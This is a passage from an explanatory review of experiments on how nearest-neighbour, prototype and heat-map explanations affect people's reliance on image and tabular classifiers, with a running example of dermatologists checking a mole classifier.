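- *Error detection*: how often they correctly accept or reject its labels.
- *Team accuracy*: how often a person's final answer is right after seeing the classifier's. Researchers call the result complementary if it beats both the person and the classifier working alone.
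- *Stated trust*: how far people say they trust the classifier or like its explanations.
- *Reliance*: whether people follow the classifier when it is right and resist it when it is wrong.

Researchers measure reliance by recording each person's answer before and after the advice. Suppose a dermatologist and a classifier each classify 80 of 100 moles correctly. They disagree on 24 moles, and each is right on 12 of those.

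| What the dermatologist does when they disagree | Follows correct advice (%) | Resists wrong advice (%) | Moles right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the classifier | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| Follows it half the time, at random | 50 | 50 | 80 |
| Always follows it | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Follows it only when it is right | 100 | 100 | 92 |

The first three rows have the same team accuracy but completely different behaviour. Simulation is a separate task, because someone can predict every answer a classifier will give without knowing which are right.

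### Nearest neighbours against heat maps

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 people without special training to accept or reject a network's labels. Everyone saw the picture, the label and the network's confidence score. Some also saw a heat map of the important pixels, and others saw the three nearest training pictures that had the predicted label. The network had labelled a third of the pictures correctly and a third wrongly, and the researchers had altered the remaining third to cause errors. The table shows how often people judged the labels correctly.

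| What people saw besides the label | ImageNet (%) | Dog breeds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Score and Grad-CAM heat map | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Score and Extremal Perturbation heat map | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Score and three nearest neighbours | 76.1 | 57.2 |

Neighbours helped most on ImageNet, which is full of everyday objects. Before each question, all participants saw three random pictures from the predicted category, so the neighbours helped by more than just showing what the category looks like. For example, when the network misclassified a bee-eater as a lorikeet, the neighbours had a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked.

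People who saw neighbours were significantly worse at judging predictions of dog breeds than people who saw only the score. The neighbours often came from a breed that looks almost identical to the right one, and few people can tell a Gordon setter from a similar mountain dog. The same problem occurs with birds. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022) lists the pairs of species that most often misled users. With a nearest-neighbour classifier, 21 users failed to reject the label "western gull" for a California gull.

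The dog result reversed when Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered pictures and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs in the original collection. People shown neighbours were then right 82.9% of the time, against 81.1% for a simple rule that accepted labels above a certain confidence. People who saw only scores, or scores with heat maps, did worse than the rule. The different mix of pictures probably explains much of the reversal. People shown neighbours or heat maps from the network tended to accept more labels, which lowers accuracy when two thirds of the labels are wrong and raises it when most are right. A hospital should therefore measure separately how often people accept right labels and how often they accept wrong ones.

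Eleven machine-learning researchers also took the ImageNet test. The six who saw neighbours averaged 76.7%, and the five who saw Grad-CAM averaged 68.0%. The groups are tiny, and the participants were experts on neural networks, so the result is weak evidence about how experts on the pictured subjects would do.

### Examples that make people agree

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) measured reliance directly. 274 participants named the birds in 12 photographs with the help of a reference picture for each species, then saw a classifier's suggestion and could change their answers. The classifier was right about seven of the 12. Some participants also saw the two pictures from the classifier's training set that were nearest to the photograph, without labels.

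| What people saw besides the suggestion | Switched to correct advice (%) | Resisted wrong advice (%) | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.1 | 88.8 | 66.9 |
| Heat map | 33.1 | 83.7 | 65.5 |
| Two nearest examples | 49.0 | 79.3 | 65.4 |
| Examples with heat maps | 50.4 | 72.7 | 63.4 |

Examples seem to have made people more willing to follow the classifier, whether it was right or wrong. The evidence is stronger for when it was wrong. Taken together, the two groups who saw examples gave up correct answers significantly more often than people who saw only the suggestion. They also took correct advice more often, but that difference was statistically significant only in comparisons that included the heat-map group.

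The same participants then had to guess the classifier's suggestion from the explanation alone. When the classifier was wrong and both examples showed the species it had suggested, people with examples did about 34 percentage points better than people with heat maps. Examples therefore helped people guess the classifier's suggestion but made them worse at resisting its errors. This can happen because two pictures of western gulls make it fairly clear that the classifier will suggest "western gull". As Casolin and colleagues acknowledge, the pictures don't show why it made that suggestion.

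Expertise may not protect people from being misled by cited examples. Casolin and colleagues describe an earlier bird experiment by Morrison and colleagues, in which experts were more easily misled than others when a wrong suggestion came with examples that correctly matched it. A dermatologist might likewise be misled by a wrong diagnosis of melanoma shown with five real melanomas. Casolin and colleagues also summarise a clinical experiment by Du and colleagues, in which doctors' acceptance of recommendations did not differ significantly between examples and feature scores.

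### The classifier's record on similar cases

The best result for examples comes from a small experiment that gave people more information about each example. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 people to think aloud as they worked. Half judged whether a person earned more than $50,000, and half a person's profession from a short biography. With each prediction they saw either scores for the important features or the two nearest training examples, each with its true label and the classifier's label.

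| Who decided | Income (% right) | Profession (% right) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 61.1 | 60.0 |
| Classifier alone | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| People with feature scores | 60.6 | 64.4 |
| People with two examples | 71.1 | 71.2 |

With examples, people and the classifier together were more accurate than either alone on both tasks. People were not just copying the neighbours' true labels, which would have made them right 63% of the time on income and 60% on profession. Feature scores made people more likely to accept the classifier's wrong predictions, but examples did not.

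The classifier's labels for the two examples seem to have mattered a great deal. The published counts for both tasks add up to 78 decisions in which people saw examples and the classifier's prediction was wrong.

| Classifier's record on the two examples | Decisions | People who still answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong on both | 23 | 87 |
| Wrong on one | 22 | 23 |
| Right on both | 33 | 27 |

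People noticed two mistakes on similar cases and used them as a warning, and this never happened when the classifier's new prediction was right. One mistake had little effect. The sample is small, each person made several of these decisions, most participants had technical jobs, and thinking aloud makes people pay more attention than they might in a busy clinic. Still, the difference is large and easy to understand.

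It also explains much of the disagreement between the experiments. Casolin and colleagues showed birds without labels, and Nguyen and colleagues took neighbours only from the predicted category, so participants in neither experiment could tell from the examples that the classifier had made mistakes nearby. An earlier experiment by Wang and Yin found no advantage for examples over feature scores, but Chen and colleagues point out that it used only examples the classifier had got right.

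A hospital could copy this design, but a network that has memorised its training photographs will label nearly all of them correctly, so its record on them would look nearly perfect whether or not the new prediction was right. A voting classifier can reduce this problem by reclassifying each cited mole by a vote of the others, though the result will still somewhat overstate its accuracy if the embedding network was also trained on that mole.

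The effort of checking an explanation also matters. Casolin and colleagues describe five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice when they were easy to check, and people used the explanations more when accuracy earned a bigger reward. Comparing two short profiles is manageable, but it is much harder to compare a new mole with five others that differ from it in a dozen small ways.

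### Finding a reason for any match

Suppose a classifier matches a mole to five malignant ones because all six photographs contain a ruler. A dermatologist looking for a medical likeness notices uneven colour in every picture and mistakes it for the reason behind the verdict. People tend to look for evidence that supports an answer they already have, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Such evidence is easy to find in pictures, since any two moles have something in common.

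One of the participants who thought aloud did something similar with text. The classifier had labelled a biography "professor" while highlighting medical words. The participant decided that the person could be a professor of medicine and accepted the label. That may well have been a sensible reading, but there was no evidence that the classifier had made the same inference. Baniecki and Biecek worried about the same habit in their car-part experiment. They add that when the screen shows only small patches, it might be hard to discover that someone has substituted their own reasoning for the classifier's.

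Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 experiments in *HIVE*, with 50 people in each. In one set of experiments, people saw a single prediction about a bird, with its explanation but without the species' name, and judged whether the prediction was right.

| Explanation | Right predictions believed (%) | Wrong predictions believed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 |
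| Grad-CAM | 72.4 | 67.2 |
| BagNet, another heat map | 75.6 | 57.6 |

Kim and colleagues attribute the belief in wrong predictions to confirmation bias. For ProtoPNet, the evidence is weak because people's scores varied so widely that 53.6% can't be distinguished from guessing, but the Grad-CAM result is well above half. People may also have trusted the classifier from the start. The study had no group that judged predictions without explanations, because the species' names were hidden and such a group would have had no basis for judging.

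Participants also rated how alike each prototype and its match looked. For ProtoTree, the correlation between their ratings and the network's similarity scores was 0.06. For ProtoPNet, the rank correlations were −0.25 and −0.52, but the reported p-values imply that each was based on only about ten data points, too few to be conclusive. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes the experiments for hiding the similarity scores, splitting the prototypes by class and asking for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities. The first objection is serious, since users need the scores to spot weak matches. But pilot participants had found the full explanations overwhelming.

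Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020) used a better control in *Play MNIST For Me!*. They showed 349 people a network's labels for handwritten digits and asked them to rate how correct each label was, from 1 to 5. Half the participants also saw the three nearest training digits with their labels, while the other half saw three unrelated digits. In one case the network had read a 6 as a 0, and the nearest training digits were zeros that looked like sixes.

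Neighbours made wrong labels look slightly better, raising their average rating from 1.62 to 1.82 in the first experiment and from 1.24 to 1.40 in the second. They had no reliable effect on the ratings of right labels. People, who are all expert at reading digits, still knew when a label was wrong. The ratings may also combine whether people thought a label was right with whether they could see how the program reached it. Helping people see how the program reached a label would be a good use of an explanation.

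That finding partly conflicts with the dog-breed experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, where influential examples made people more cautious about good and bad classifiers alike. The difference may come from how the examples were chosen. Nearest neighbours nearly always look like the new picture, while influence methods often return outliers that would make people hesitate.

### What people say they prefer

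Trust in the digit classifier depended on how many mistakes people saw, and showing the neighbours made no significant difference. People who saw error rates of 3% or 4% trusted the classifier most. Oddly, those who saw more errors also rated each error as more correct. The average rating was 1.23 when 3% of the labels were wrong and 1.99 when 60% were.

Asking people which explanations they like is a poor way to choose between them. In the experiment with incomes and biographies, 11 people preferred feature scores and 10 preferred examples, but seven of the 11 had done better with examples. Users of a bird-identification app interviewed for *Help Me Help the AI* (2022) found whole examples intuitive but uninformative. They tended to like prototypes best, partly because prototypes mark the relevant parts of the bird.

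People will also accept lower accuracy to get an explanation. Participants in the *HIVE* experiments wanted a classifier without explanations to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they would choose it for a low-risk task, and 10.9 points more accurate for a high-risk one. They gave these answers after struggling to use the explanations. When they learned their scores, they lowered their ratings of how well they understood the method.

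### Showing the rival label as well

If seeing five malignant moles makes the prediction "malignant" look right to a dermatologist, showing five benign ones as well might restore some doubt, because the dermatologist would have to compare two possible answers instead of looking for support for one.

Kim and colleagues tried a version of this. They showed people explanations for four possible predictions, with the class names hidden, and asked which prediction was right. With ProtoPNet, people chose correctly 54.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. That is encouraging, but the classifier had labelled all of those pictures correctly. For pictures it had labelled wrongly, they tested only the heat maps, and accuracy with Grad-CAM fell from 71.2% to 26.4%, which is no better than guessing. When the classifier is wrong, which is when a dermatologist would need the remedy, it is untested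 with prototypes and failed with Grad-CAM.

In Wang and Yin's experiment, people always saw one example from the predicted class and one from another, and they did no better than with feature scores. Chen and colleagues suspect that the examples were often not very similar to the new case. A benign mole that looks nothing like the patient's would make a prediction of "malignant" seem more certain, so the examples from other classes need to be the ones most similar to the new case.

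Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019), in *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, tested two kinds of example on 1,150 users of QuickDraw, a game in which a network guesses what people are drawing. Normative examples show how other people drew the intended object. Comparative examples show similar drawings of other things. After the network failed to recognise a drawing, people who saw normative examples felt they understood it better and thought it more capable, though thinking more highly of a classifier just after it has failed is a doubtful benefit. Comparative examples did not always improve people's opinion, possibly because they exposed the network's limits. That may be a drawback in a game, but a hospital would want its staff to see those limits.

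None of these experiments tested whether people catch more wrong predictions when the nearest rival examples are added to the same set of nearest examples. Rival examples are still worth trying, because a voting classifier already uses them in its vote, so showing them takes almost no extra work. They should be shown with their weights in the vote. If "malignant" won by 95% to 5%, two equal rows of photographs without weights would wrongly suggest a close vote.

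Two designs for medical staff let the user interact with the examples. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (Suresh, Lewis and colleagues) presents an interface that shows a heart recording's nearest neighbours, individually and in summary, beside an editor for changing the recording and watching the output. *Interactive Example-based Explanations to Improve Health Professionals' Onboarding with AI* (Lee, Ng and colleagues) uses interactive examples to introduce health professionals to a system before they rely on it, aiming to reduce reliance on its wrong outputs. Editing seems more promising against confirmation bias, because a dermatologist who erases the ruler from an image and sees the prediction change can no longer believe that colour explained it.

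### Whether it matters that the citation is true

Most of these experiments don't show whether people benefit from faithful citations, because they never compare faithful citations with unfaithful ones. Su and colleagues make this point about three studies in which people preferred other explanations to examples, since none of the example-based systems tested was faithful. The favourable results have the same weakness. For the ImageNet pictures and the digits, the classifier was an ordinary network, and a separate search found the input's neighbours. For the incomes and biographies, the search was also separate, but the classifier was a random forest, which decides by a vote of many decision trees. In all three cases, the classifier reached its answer without using the examples shown.

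Those neighbours could still help. Someone checking whether a bird is a lorikeet benefits from good pictures of lorikeets, wherever they come from. Faithfulness should matter more when someone is trying to predict how the classifier will behave on new cases, such as moles photographed without rulers.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews three experiments, about birds, architectural styles and logic puzzles, in which deliberately wrong explanations lowered people's performance. But those explanations generally clashed with the picture or the puzzle, which an attentive person can notice. If a classifier cites a similar-looking mole that played no part in its prediction, there is no such clash to notice.

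Baer and colleagues varied how accurately explanations reflected the classifier, using highlighted regions of a graph instead of examples. They had invented the graphs and the classification rule, so they knew which region mattered. They gave 200 people highlights that overlapped with that region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, let them practise with feedback, and then asked them to predict the classifier's answers. People did worse at 70% and 55% than at 100%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, and lowering the overlap from 70% to 55% made no further difference.

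Even with perfect highlights, only some participants predicted well above chance, and some of those who did described the wrong rule. People's ratings of their own understanding matched their performance only when the highlights were fully correct. If citations work the same way, small gains in faithfulness may not help users, and users given bad citations won't know they have misunderstood.

This experiment would be easy to run with a voting classifier's cited examples, because researchers know exactly which moles carried the most weight. They could show some dermatologists the top five moles and show others the same display with one, three or all five replaced by equally convincing lookalikes that had no vote. Each group would then predict the classifier's verdict on moles where the ruler suggests one diagnosis and the border suggests the other.
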